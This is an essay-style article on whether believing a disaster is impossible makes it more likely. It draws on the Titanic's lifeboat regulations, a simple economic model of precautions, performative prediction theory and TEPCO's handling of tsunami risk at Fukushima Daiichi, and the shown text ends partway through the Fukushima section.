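# Complacency as a safety hazard: does believing a catastrophe is impossible make it more likely?

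## The claim that believing in safety causes disasters

Engineers, accident investigators and management writers have long held that people who run ships, reactors and spacecraft tend to become sure that a disaster cannot happen and stop guarding against it, which makes it more likely or more deadly. This state of mind is usually called complacency. The best-known statement of the idea is the "Titanic effect", in the wording of the computer scientist and consultant Gerald Weinberg in *The Secrets of Consulting* (1985): "The thought that disaster is impossible often leads to an unthinkable disaster."

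In a 2012 conference paper quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Gemma Innes-Jones listed what people have meant by "complacency", from ignoring warning signs to boredom to trust in automation. It is more useful to define complacency narrowly, as confidence in safety that exceeds the evidence and reduces precaution or attention. A precaution is anything that takes money, time or effort and is done to make an accident less likely or less harmful, including looking for warning signs. By this definition, a confident crew that keeps up every drill is not complacent, nor is one that drops a drill because good evidence shows it is useless.

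The phrase "Titanic effect" is older than Weinberg's book. Kenneth Watt, a zoologist at the University of California at Davis, published *The Titanic Effect: Planning for the Unthinkable* in 1974, and Northcott (1974) reviewed it in *The Canadian Field-Naturalist*. Watt worried about whole countries as well as machines, and complained to Time that the United States was not seriously planning for its future. Safety engineers who later took up the phrase report Watt as claiming that the more people believe a disaster is possible and plan for it, the smaller it turns out to be. Computer scientists had their own versions by the mid-1980s, and two of them appear in Leveson, Spencer and colleagues' *RISKS-2.15* (1986), an issue of an online digest on computer hazards. J.A.N. Lee wrote that the severity of a failure is "directly proportional" to the strength of the designer's belief that the system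 cannot fail. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher, suggested that this happens because people who think a system is completely safe neglect ordinary safety measures, as the Titanic's owners neglected lifeboats.

Weinberg's sentence is about whether a disaster happens, while Watt's and Lee's are about how bad it is. The difference matters for the Titanic because lifeboats can't prevent a ship from hitting an iceberg.

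### Three beliefs behind "it cannot happen"

Weinberg's maxim is about the belief that a disaster is impossible. Few engineers would defend that belief in writing, and people arguing about complacency often switch from it to two milder ones: that the accident is too unlikely to matter, and that it is unlikely but worth guarding against.

Suppose a precaution costs £100 a voyage and removes a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the ship. If the loss would come to £500,000, the precaution saves £50 a voyage on average, and a sensible owner skips it. If the loss would come to £50 million, it saves £5,000, and a sensible owner buys it. These two owners agree about the probability and choose differently only because the stakes differ. But an owner who thinks sinking is impossible would not buy the precaution at any price, however large the potential loss.

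An owner who judges an accident too unlikely to matter may be right. The judgement is complacent when the owner acts on a lower probability than the evidence allows.

### The chain from belief to accident

A belief in safety can cause disasters only if it leads people to take fewer precautions, and if fewer precautions make an accident more likely or more harmful. The problem grows only if no accident happens for long enough to strengthen the belief.

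In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson explain this through changes in oversight. An industry with many accidents attracts close inspection, and the accidents fall. After a while people stop believing that accidents will occur and come to see the inspectors as an expensive nuisance, and managers under budget pressure cut training, certification and monitoring. Risk rises, but accidents do not follow at once because the system has inertia. The delay makes the cuts look harmless, and when accidents do return, it is hard to connect them with a decision made years earlier.

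Marais and Leveson draw these as balancing loops, which tend to correct themselves, as when an accident brings inspectors back. On their account, complacency does not have to grow without limit, though it may take a disaster to correct it.

Belief in safety can fail to cause a disaster for several reasons. The law may require a precaution regardless of what anyone believes, or the precaution people abandon may have been useless. A record without accidents is also sometimes good evidence that a system is safe, in which case people who grow more confident are learning from that evidence.

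### Two research traditions and a rival

Safety culture means the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident through reports by a nuclear safety group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. Researchers in this tradition explain an organisation's precautions by what its managers and staff take seriously. Leveson, in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, cites management commitment as the most important factor separating organisations with low accident rates from those with high ones.

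A second group of researchers studied high-reliability organisations, which run a dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. In their examples, which included aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, they found that staff feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything. If the researchers are right, good habits can stop staff from becoming complacent in the first place.

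After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems produce "normal accidents", which follow from the design and which nobody can foresee or prevent. Such systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. On Perrow's view, even a perfectly humble and watchful operator would still have the accident, so complacency is at most a side issue.

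Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both camps. They point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart, so its record is poor evidence about tightly coupled systems. They also argue, against Perrow, that people can limit the harm of accidents they cannot foresee. Lifeboats, for example, are useful even if nobody has listed every way the ship might sink.

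### What people said about the Titanic

The White Star liner Titanic struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912, on its first voyage, and sank in under three hours. About 1,500 people died. The ship is an example of the Titanic effect only if someone responsible for the ship believed beforehand that it was safe from sinking.

Howells (2012), in *The Unsinkable Myth*, argues that nobody really called the Titanic unsinkable until after it sank, when the public wanted a moral for a random event and found one in the old story of pride and punishment. He adds that the Olympic, a nearly identical sister ship, never got the label because it didn't sink.

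*How the Titanic Became 'Unsinkable'* collects documents that contradict him, starting with a White Star brochure of September 1910 that described the Olympic and the Titanic as "designed to be unsinkable". In October 1910 the *New York Times* reported a claim that the Olympic would be "practically unsinkable", and a trade journal, *The Shipbuilder*, used the same phrase in 1911. In private letters, people left out the qualifiers. Albert Ervine, one of the builders' men aboard, wrote to his mother on 11 April 1912 that a collision with another ship could not possibly sink the Titanic.

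Howells has a stronger case about the more dramatic stories. Captain Edward Smith's boast that the ship could be cut in pieces and still float comes from recollections published after the sinking, one of them written in 1944. The best evidence dates from after the collision but before the outcome was known. On the morning of 15 April, before he knew the ship had sunk, Philip Franklin, vice-president of the company that controlled White Star, told reporters that it was "absolutely unsinkable" and that it made no difference what it hit. A week later, Harold Sanderson, a director of the company that owned the ship, told its board that they had believed both ships "practically unsinkable".

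Taken literally, "practically unsinkable" means that sinking is too unlikely to matter, and this belief had an engineering basis. Leveson explains that the Titanic could float with four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded, and that no earlier accident had damaged more than four. Scientific American notes that the ship's reputation may also have benefited from the Olympic's return to port after a collision that flooded two compartments. The iceberg opened five of the Titanic's compartments. Leveson criticizes the failure to provide for the four-compartment assumption being wrong, though she does not call the assumption itself foolish.

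### The lifeboats and the rule

Lord Mersey, who led the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, set out the lifeboat figures in its *Board of Trade's Administration*. The Board of Trade was the ministry that regulated British shipping.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Boat places the rules required | 962 |
| Boat places the ship carried | 1,178 |
| People aboard | 2,201 |
| People the ship could lawfully carry | 3,547 |

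The required number came from an 1894 table that set lifeboat capacity by a ship's tonnage, not by the number of people aboard. The table's top category was "10,000 and upwards", which was sensible enough when the largest emigrant steamer afloat measured 12,952 tons. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons, but the law required no more lifeboat capacity for it than for a ship less than a quarter of its size.

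The outdated rule doesn't rule out belief as a cause of the shortage, because somebody had to decide, for eighteen years, to leave the table unchanged. For most of that period it was Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser, and the inquiry asked him why. He gave seven reasons, recorded in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers*. Four were grounds for thinking a great loss of life unlikely: the trade had a clean record, ships were getting stronger, the agreed routes avoided ice and fog, and wireless could summon help. Two were doubts about the boats themselves, since Chalmers thought that a crew could not launch more than about sixteen quickly and that extra boats would need extra men to handle them. The last was that shipowners were already exceeding the rules voluntarily.

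Confidence in safety was therefore a large part, but not all, of the reason for the delay. Mersey saw "much force" in the explanation but found that it did not justify leaving the table unchanged.

Even after the sinking, Chalmers told the inquiry that he would not extend the scale, and that fewer boats might have saved more people because the officers would have taken care to fill them. Counsel pointed out that even full boats would have left many people behind. If trust in strong hulls had been his main reason, the loss of the ship should have made him reconsider, so perhaps the practical objections mattered more to him than the order of his list suggests. Or he may have dismissed the accident as a freak. The West Coast Times' *The Titanic Inquiry* (1912) reports him saying that it taught no lessons because it was extraordinary. The same article reports that his successor called for at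 least 26 boats.

Bruce Ismay, White Star's chairman, later blamed the law, which he supposed was based on the assumption that great liners were unsinkable. He had an obvious interest in blaming the law, and its history does not support him. Under an Act of 1855, long before anyone advertised an unsinkable liner, a ship with 1,200 people aboard needed boats for only 216 of them. The rules that replaced it did not require places for everyone either, as a speaker reminded the Commons (Hansard, 1912). Officials had long doubted that open boats would save many people in mid-ocean unless another ship was close by. A good safety record does not always make officials complacent, either. In 1886 a Board of Trade committee remarked on how few lives the Atlantic emigrant trade had lost, but in the same passage it called the boats "quite inadequate" and asked for twice as many.

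Trust in the hull does show in the rules the Board was preparing next. One of the 1894 rules already let a ship with efficient watertight compartments carry half as many additional boats, although White Star never asked for the concession. In February 1911 the Board's principal ship surveyor, Mr Archer, drafted a new scale that would have given the Titanic room for everyone aboard. But he also proposed to enlarge the concession, so that the ship would be "her own lifeboat", and that would have cut the places to 1,750. Even if the new rules had been in force, some 450 of the people aboard could have been left without a seat. Archer told the inquiry that he had since changed his mind and would abolish the concession.

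The rule set only a minimum, so White Star, the ship's owner, could have carried more lifeboats. Yu reports in *The Sinking of the Unsinkable Titanic* that the company wanted to keep the view from the deck clear, and that managers thought of lifeboats as ferries to a rescue ship. Ferries can make several trips, so they need far fewer seats, provided that the liner sinks slowly and help is near. Confidence in those two conditions probably did more harm than the word "unsinkable", because even a manager who admitted that the ship might sink could think more boats were unnecessary.

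The legal minimum was so low because the table was out of date, and the table stayed that way largely because of confidence in the trade. It is less certain that more boats would have saved everyone. By the American inquiry's figures, which Yu cites, about 705 people survived, so more than 450 of the existing lifeboat places went unused. Belief that the ship was unsinkable contributed directly to this. Lawrence Beesley, a survivor, recalled passengers repeating that the ship could not sink and that they need only wait for another to arrive. But the officers also did not know how many people a boat could safely hold, and one took "women and children" to mean that no men could board.

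The Titanic was travelling at about 22 knots after at least six ice warnings, not all of which reached the bridge. Whether belief in the ship's safety helped cause the collision, as distinct from the number of deaths, depends on why it was going that fast. According to Museums Worcestershire's *Repercussions* (2021), the American inquiry accused Captain Edward Smith of "overconfidence", while the British inquiry decided that he was not to blame. The ship's fifth officer, Harold Lowe, testified that the normal practice was to keep going and rely on the lookouts to see ice in time. If captains did the same in ships that nobody had called unsinkable, Smith's belief that the Titanic was safe explains little about why it hit the iceberg.

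## How a belief can change the probability of an accident

Confidence in the ship was only one of several reasons the Titanic's owners and regulators acted as they did. A small mathematical model can isolate that confidence and show how much a mistaken belief alone can raise the chance of an accident.

In economists' standard model of precaution, described in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), x is spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes harm h. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. The people in this model know p(x), and we can use it to study complacency just by letting them be wrong about p(x).

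### The model

Suppose the accident has probability p₀ if nobody takes precautions, and spending x on precautions cuts this to p₀e^(−kx). The number k measures how well precautions work. If k = 1, each unit of spending cuts the remaining probability by about 63%. If the accident happens, it costs L.

The people in charge do not know p₀. They act on a believed probability b, which is their estimate of the chance of an accident if they do nothing, and they choose x to minimise

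x + bLe^(−kx)

They expect one more unit of spending to save kbLe^(−kx), which shrinks as x grows. They keep spending until this saving falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. That happens when e^(−kx) = 1/(kbL), or x = ln(kbL)/k. If kbL is 1 or less, they expect even the first unit to save no more than it costs, so they spend nothing.

The accident itself depends on p₀, whatever anyone believes. Putting their choice of x into p₀e^(−kx) gives the actual probability:

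- p₀/(kbL), if kbL is above 1
- p₀, if kbL is 1 or less

So as long as people still spend something on precautions, the danger doubles when they halve their estimate of the probability of an accident. The same formula covers precautions that reduce only the harm, such as lifeboats, because the probability and the loss appear in the calculation only multiplied together. It therefore fits Watt's and Lee's versions of the claim as well as Weinberg's.

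The table takes p₀ = 0.1, k = 1 and L = 1,000.

| Believed probability | Spending | Actual probability | Average accident loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 4.6 | 0.001 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

The last two rows are identical because people stop spending once b falls to 1/(kL), here one in a thousand, and a lower belief can't reduce their spending below zero. In a single decision like this one, believing that an accident is impossible does no more harm than believing that its probability is below the threshold. A manager who puts the chance of the ship sinking at one in 2,000 leaves it just as exposed as a manager who calls it unsinkable.

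The two managers act differently when the possible loss is larger. If the loss is 1,000,000, the threshold drops to one in a million, and the manager who conceded one in 2,000 now spends 6.2. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, takes its title from the principle that a bigger possible loss justifies acting on a smaller probability. The paper also discusses the objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", that anybody could then forbid almost anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. It replies that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny for artificial intelligence, its main concern, but this doesn't answer the general objection. In the model the problem is fairly mild, because spending grows with the logarithm of the loss, so a claimed catastrophe a million times worse adds only about 14 units of spending. It would be more serious for a yes-or-no decision,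 such as whether to ban an experiment.

Overestimating the danger also leaves people worse off, though not by much in this example. People who think the accident is certain overestimate its probability by a factor of ten. They spend 6.9 when 4.6 would be enough, and are 1.4 worse off in total. People who underestimate the probability by a factor of ten are 6.7 worse off, and those who underestimate it by a factor of 100 are 94.4 worse off.

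This comparison makes worrying look better than it is, because the hazard in the table is real. If the true p₀ is one in 10,000 but people treat it as one in ten, they spend 4.6 to prevent an average loss of 0.1. About 21 false alarms of this kind cost as much as ignoring the one real hazard, and a large organisation may have far more than 21 things to worry about. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) makes this point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. To prevent the accident, NASA would have had to attend to every warning sign that looked as serious as the one about the seals.

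### Beliefs that alter what they are about

So far b has been an estimate of the danger without precautions. But when people say how risky something is, they often mean the risk with current precautions in place. That risk depends on what they do, which depends on how large they believe it is.

Let f(q) be the actual probability of the accident when people believe the probability is q and act on that belief. The belief is calibrated if f(q) = q, so that it is still correct after people have acted on it. Suppose f is continuous, so a small change in belief never makes the actual probability jump, and never rises, so a higher q never makes the accident more likely. Then exactly one belief is calibrated.

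*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple graphical proof that a belief of this kind exists. The proof uses a square with the belief along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where belief and outcome are equal. If the line also never rises, it can meet the diagonal only once, because the diagonal always rises.

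People who are sure that an accident cannot happen take no precautions, so f(0) is the probability of the accident without precautions. Their belief is calibrated only if f(0) = 0, which means that the accident could not happen even in an unguarded system. A plant that is safe because its staff work hard at safety does not meet this condition.

The mathematics comes from a dispute about economics. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so turn out wrong. Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani about prices (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon about election forecasts. They showed that at least one published forecast would still come true if the outcome varied continuously with the forecast. In the accident case there is only one, because of the extra assumption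 that worry never increases the danger. Where it can, as in a bank run, there may be several.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters might never find the correct forecast even though it exists, because they would need to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe them. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

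Sudden reactions to a forecast can also make an accurate forecast impossible. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half. Suppose distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. Then a forecast above one half prevents the outbreak it predicts, and any other forecast lets the outbreak happen, so no forecast matches the actual chance of an outbreak.

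Computer scientists now study such problems as "performative prediction", a field that began with a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always make predictions that are calibrated to within a small error, however abruptly people react to them. He also shows that calibrated predictions can be very poor, and may even explain none of the variation in what happens.

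The accident model has a similar flaw. Suppose managers use the risk they think they are running, q, as b when they decide what to spend. With the numbers in the table, f(q) is 0.0001/q for any q above the threshold, and this equals q when q is 0.01. So the managers in the third row are exactly right about the risk they run, but it is ten times the risk they would run if they knew the risk without precautions. Their mistake is to use a figure that already reflects their precautions to decide how much precaution to take.

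At a stable point, accidents happen exactly as often as people expect, so experience won't correct their beliefs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Managers who begin with the correct 0.1 can fall into the same confusion. They spend 4.6 and bring the actual probability down to 0.001. If they then adopt 0.001 as their new estimate, they stop spending and the probability returns to 0.1. If they notice, they start spending again, and the cycle can repeat. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the general problem as a loop in which somebody fits a model, people react to it, and the data shift. The managers' loop resembles the cycle of inspection and neglect that Marais and Leveson describe, but it can start without budget pressure if managers mistake the probability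 of an accident with the spending for the probability without it.

The solution is to keep a probability for each choice, such as "one in ten if we do nothing, one in a thousand if we spend 4.6". Both statements stay true whatever the managers decide. Boeken and colleagues solve the Covid-19 puzzle this way, forecasting many cases without distancing and few with it. They prove that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it prompts and nothing else links the action to the outcome.

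People seem to judge a risk differently depending on whether they assume precautions are in place. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, a study of advice about mobile-phone radiation, notes that questionnaires usually ask how dangerous something is without saying whether to count precautions. In earlier research cited in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, respondents rated the risk much higher when the question specified that no precautions were in place. Someone who answers "quite safe" to the vaguer question may therefore be right and not complacent.

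Floods show what can happen when people confuse the two numbers. Yudkowsky reports research by Burton and colleagues, published in 1978, which found that dams and levees make floods rarer but apparently also give people a false sense of security. People take fewer precautions, so each flood does much more damage, and the average yearly damage goes up. The model can reproduce this if a levee cuts p₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 and residents who had been spending 4.6 on precautions, and losing 1 on average, think themselves safe and spend nothing. Their average loss then rises to 10. If they had responded correctly to the lower risk, they would have halved their spending and still lost only 1 on average.

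### Why zero is different from nearly zero

In the table, believing that the probability of an accident is zero does no more damage than believing it is one in a thousand, but the two beliefs have different effects once new evidence arrives.

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except a statement that is true or false by logic alone. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The reason is that Bayes' theorem revises a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however large the factor.

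Two managers both spend nothing at first. The first thinks the design has a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that would make p₀ equal to 0.1, and that there is no danger without the flaw. The second assigns the flaw a probability of zero. Both then see a warning sign that is 1,000 times more likely if the flaw exists than if it doesn't. The first manager's probability for the flaw rises to about one in 1,000, which makes b about one in 10,000, still below the threshold. After a second, independent warning of the same strength, that probability is about one half, b is 0.05, and the first manager spends 3.9. The second manager's probability for the flaw stays at zero after both warnings, so this manager still spends nothing.

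A manager who puts the chance of an accident at one in a million has an advantage over one who puts it at zero only if warnings are free. A manager who thinks the danger is too small to justify any spending may not pay for the inspection that would have revealed the flaw. The estimate of one in a million can then go uncorrected, just as an estimate of zero would.

Few people who call an event impossible give it a probability of literally zero. Even Philip Franklin of White Star's parent company stopped denying that the Titanic had sunk. In ordinary speech, "impossible" often means a small probability that nobody has worked out. Yudkowsky imagines an expert on an explosive that a strong radio signal can set off. The expert is 99% confident that this takes more than 500 terawatts. When asked whether 10 terawatts might be enough, he answers "Impossible", although he has just allowed a 1% chance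 that the true figure is below 500.

Careful scientists can make a subtler version of this mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, they argue, this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

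P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall estimate should be about 1,000 times the report's. That added risk would remain even if the report called the catastrophe impossible.

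One in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. Serious errors also occur in the hard sciences. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

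Michelangelo Mangano co-authored an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference, he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is lower than the rate at which people make mistakes.

The safety argument for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, had around 30 steps and put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of failing. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw in it, after the machine had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but observers on any planet would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous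 the universe was. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

That episode supports both sides. The experts had missed a real flaw, as Ord and colleagues would expect, but the flaw hid no danger. The weak point in Ord and colleagues' argument is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning fails, which they admit is very hard to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the revised figure is only two in a billion, and the report was nearly right. Their argument is strongest as a demand for evidence. Anyone who relies on the one-in-a-billion figure needs a separate reason to think that a mistaken argument would be harmless. Independent arguments can provide that reason, and the black-hole analysis had three, each of which would hold if the one before it failed.

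Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that, by their reasoning, people should not drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that is harmless either. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

Allowing for error in the report raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million, but this changes spending on precautions only when the possible loss is very large. With a loss of 1,000, as in the table, both probabilities are far below the threshold at which spending is worthwhile, so people rightly spend nothing. With a loss of 100 million, the threshold is one in 100 million, which lies between the two probabilities. A manager who trusts the report then spends nothing, while one who allows for error spends 4.6.

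### When believing in safety does no harm

In the model, a belief affects the probability of an accident only by changing how much people spend on preventing it, so the belief has no effect on that probability when spending would make no difference. For example, believing that a volcano won't erupt doesn't make an eruption more likely, but it may make one deadlier if people who could have moved away stay.

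Neglecting a precaution does no harm if the precaution does not work. American courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of injury multiplied by the size of the loss. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* notes that the probability in this formula should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury, since precautions seldom remove a risk entirely. In the model, if k is 0.001 and the loss is 1,000, the threshold is 1, and people should spend nothing on precautions even if they are certain an accident will happen. If Sir Alfred Chalmers was right that a crew could not launch extra lifeboats in time, he could oppose carrying them without overestimating the safety of the hull.

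A belief also does little harm when somebody else decides on the precautions and enforces them. An inspector who can keep the ship in port, for example, does not have to change the owner's mind. The threat of having to pay damages afterwards is a weaker safeguard. In Shavell's model, the law can induce owners to take the right amount of care by making them pay either for every accident or only when they have been careless, but this assumes that they know the risk. An owner who puts the chance of an accident at one in 1,000 does nothing under either rule, because he expects to pay 1 in damages if he takes no precautions and would have to spend 4.6 to meet the proper standard of care.

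An owner can also neglect precautions without holding a false belief. If the owner would bear only 1% of the loss, L is 10 instead of 1,000, and the owner spends nothing on precautions even with the correct belief of 0.1. The ship is as unsafe as if its owner thought it unsinkable, but correcting beliefs would not make it safer.

Finally, people may believe a system is safe because it really is safe. If p₀ is below the threshold, spending nothing is the right decision. This makes the claim harder to test by comparing organisations, since better equipment may make some of them both more confident and less prone to accidents. Other organisations are safe only because of their precautions. Their managers can be equally confident and correct, as long as they do not treat the low accident rate as a reason to stop taking those precautions.

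## How the belief removes precautions: the case of Fukushima

In the model, a lower estimate of the danger only cuts spending on precautions. In a real organisation, it can remove precautions in four ways. Money and staff go to problems that seem more urgent. People stop investigating the danger because they think they already know the answer. If a warning reaches them, they explain it away. And an organisation that has told everyone it is safe finds it awkward to prepare for an accident, because doing so looks like admitting there is a danger.

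All four appear in the history of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. The evidence is unusually good because the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), published a long analysis of its own failings, and court cases later revealed much of what it left out.

### Disasters that build up unnoticed

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave the classic account of how organisations miss a growing danger. In a 1976 paper he compared the official inquiries into three British disasters, including the 1966 collapse of a colliery waste tip onto a school at Aberfan, and he expanded the argument in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. Turner held that a disaster usually has an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that contradict the accepted beliefs about a hazard pile up unnoticed or not understood. Typically,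 several people each hold part of the relevant information but never put it together, and officials dismiss complaints from outsiders. They may also be busy with a real but different problem, which Turner called a decoy.

The American sociologist Ron Westrum described a habit of thought that can prolong an incubation period, which he called the "fallacy of centrality". People who believe they are well placed to hear about a problem take silence as proof that there is no problem, but silence is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed the problem and reported it. Westrum suggested that American doctors took so long to recognise that some parents were injuring their children because paediatricians assumed they would know if this were happening.

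### The accident and TEPCO's account of it

*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) reconstructs the accident. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, and the three reactors then running shut down automatically. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because it keeps producing heat, and most cooling systems need electricity. The earthquake had cut every power line to the plant, but the emergency diesel generators started. About 45 minutes later a tsunami wrecked the seawater pumps, knocked out eleven of the twelve generators in service, and flooded the batteries of units 1 and 2. Over the next three days all three reactors lost cooling and their fuel melted.

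The fallacy of centrality affected even the emergency response. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling device that works without pumps. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), managers at the plant's emergency headquarters heard before the tsunami that the condenser was running, and did not hear afterwards that it had stopped. They believed until about midnight that it was still working. The journalist Toshihiro Okuyama wrote the chapter on TEPCO for an independent commission that reviewed the accident ten years later. In *TEPCO and its governance*, he writes that the operator in charge of the condenser and his immediate superior knew it had stopped, but the news did not reach even the shift supervisor in the same control room.

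TEPCO's 2013 analysis replaced a June 2012 report that concluded employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. Critics called that report self-justifying. Takafumi Anegawa, a senior engineer, began the new analysis on his own initiative. Okuyama reports that other departments fought it because it would "sell out" former directors who were likely to face lawsuits. People seldom invent admissions that could cost their employer money, so the analysis deserves more trust than most corporate statements.

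TEPCO's confession is not neutral, though, because the company also had something to gain from it. Anegawa thought that TEPCO would never run a reactor again if it showed no more remorse than it had in 2012. The confession describes the attitudes of the whole organisation but leaves out who decided what.

### Thirty minutes without power

In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the reactor safety guidelines, said plants must be able to withstand a "short-term" loss of all mains and generator power. A senior executive told Acton and Hibbs that the industry took "short-term" to mean thirty minutes or less. Operators did not have to show that a plant could survive a longer loss. Kitamura, who writes from inside the industry, complains in *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?* (2013) that the commission excluded long blackouts without looking at conditions in the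 plants.

The commission had some reason to be confident, because the Japanese grid was very reliable. One executive told Acton and Hibbs that the industry "fundamentally believed" the grid would be back within about half an hour. But the grid's record was based on ordinary faults, such as lightning strikes, which do not damage the grid and the backup generators together.

Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail only one time in 10,000. But if both are in the same basement, a flood can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both is then at least the chance of such a flood. Okuyama notes that at Fukushima Daiichi, all the emergency generators for units 1, 3 and 5 were underground, as were the batteries for units 1, 2 and 4. A single flood could therefore reach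 much of TEPCO's spare equipment.

Between 1994 and 2002 TEPCO prepared for severe accidents, which exceed what a plant is designed to withstand and damage the reactor core. It installed vents to relieve pressure in the containment, the strong shell around the reactor, and arranged for neighbouring units to share generators. It then added no further measures. According to TEPCO, managers saw no new knowledge that called for more, and regular safety reviews had found that the risk of core damage was no higher than at foreign reactors.

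The measures dealt with accidents that begin inside the plant, such as a burst pipe. TEPCO's reactor-safety staff expected an outside event, such as an earthquake or flood, to do more damage, yet the company took no notable measures against one over the next ten years. When staff proposed more electrical connections between units, the company ranked the proposal low on its list of risks because it guarded against something rare, and they struggled to get money for it.

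The published risk figures made stopping look reasonable. In 2002 and 2004 TEPCO reported that the containment of units 1 to 4 would fail between 1.0 and 1.5 times in 100 million years. Okuyama points out that these figures left out earthquakes and tsunamis. By December 2004, TEPCO estimated that a tsunami higher than the ground under those units would occur slightly less than once in 100,000 years, and its engineers knew that such a wave would almost certainly wreck the reactors. The tsunami risk alone was therefore at least several hundred times the published figure. Anyone who treated the published figure as the whole risk made the mistake that Ord and colleagues describe.

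### How high a wave to expect

TEPCO had to choose a design height for tsunamis, the highest wave the plant should withstand. The main buildings of units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level and the seawater pumps at about 4 metres.

| Year | Basis | Height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest recorded local tsunami, caused by the 1960 Chilean earthquake | 3.1 |
| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4 to 5.7 |
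| 2008 | TEPCO's internal calculation from a government warning | up to 15.7 |
| 2011 | Estimated height of the actual wave just before landfall | 13.1 |

According to Acton and Hibbs, the water in 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level in many places on the slope where the main buildings stood.

TEPCO adopted the second figure voluntarily, raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight. Its managers thought the new method was cautious because it gave heights about twice those of the largest recorded tsunami. But the method assumed that no large tsunami would start in the ocean trench off Fukushima, since nobody had a record of one.

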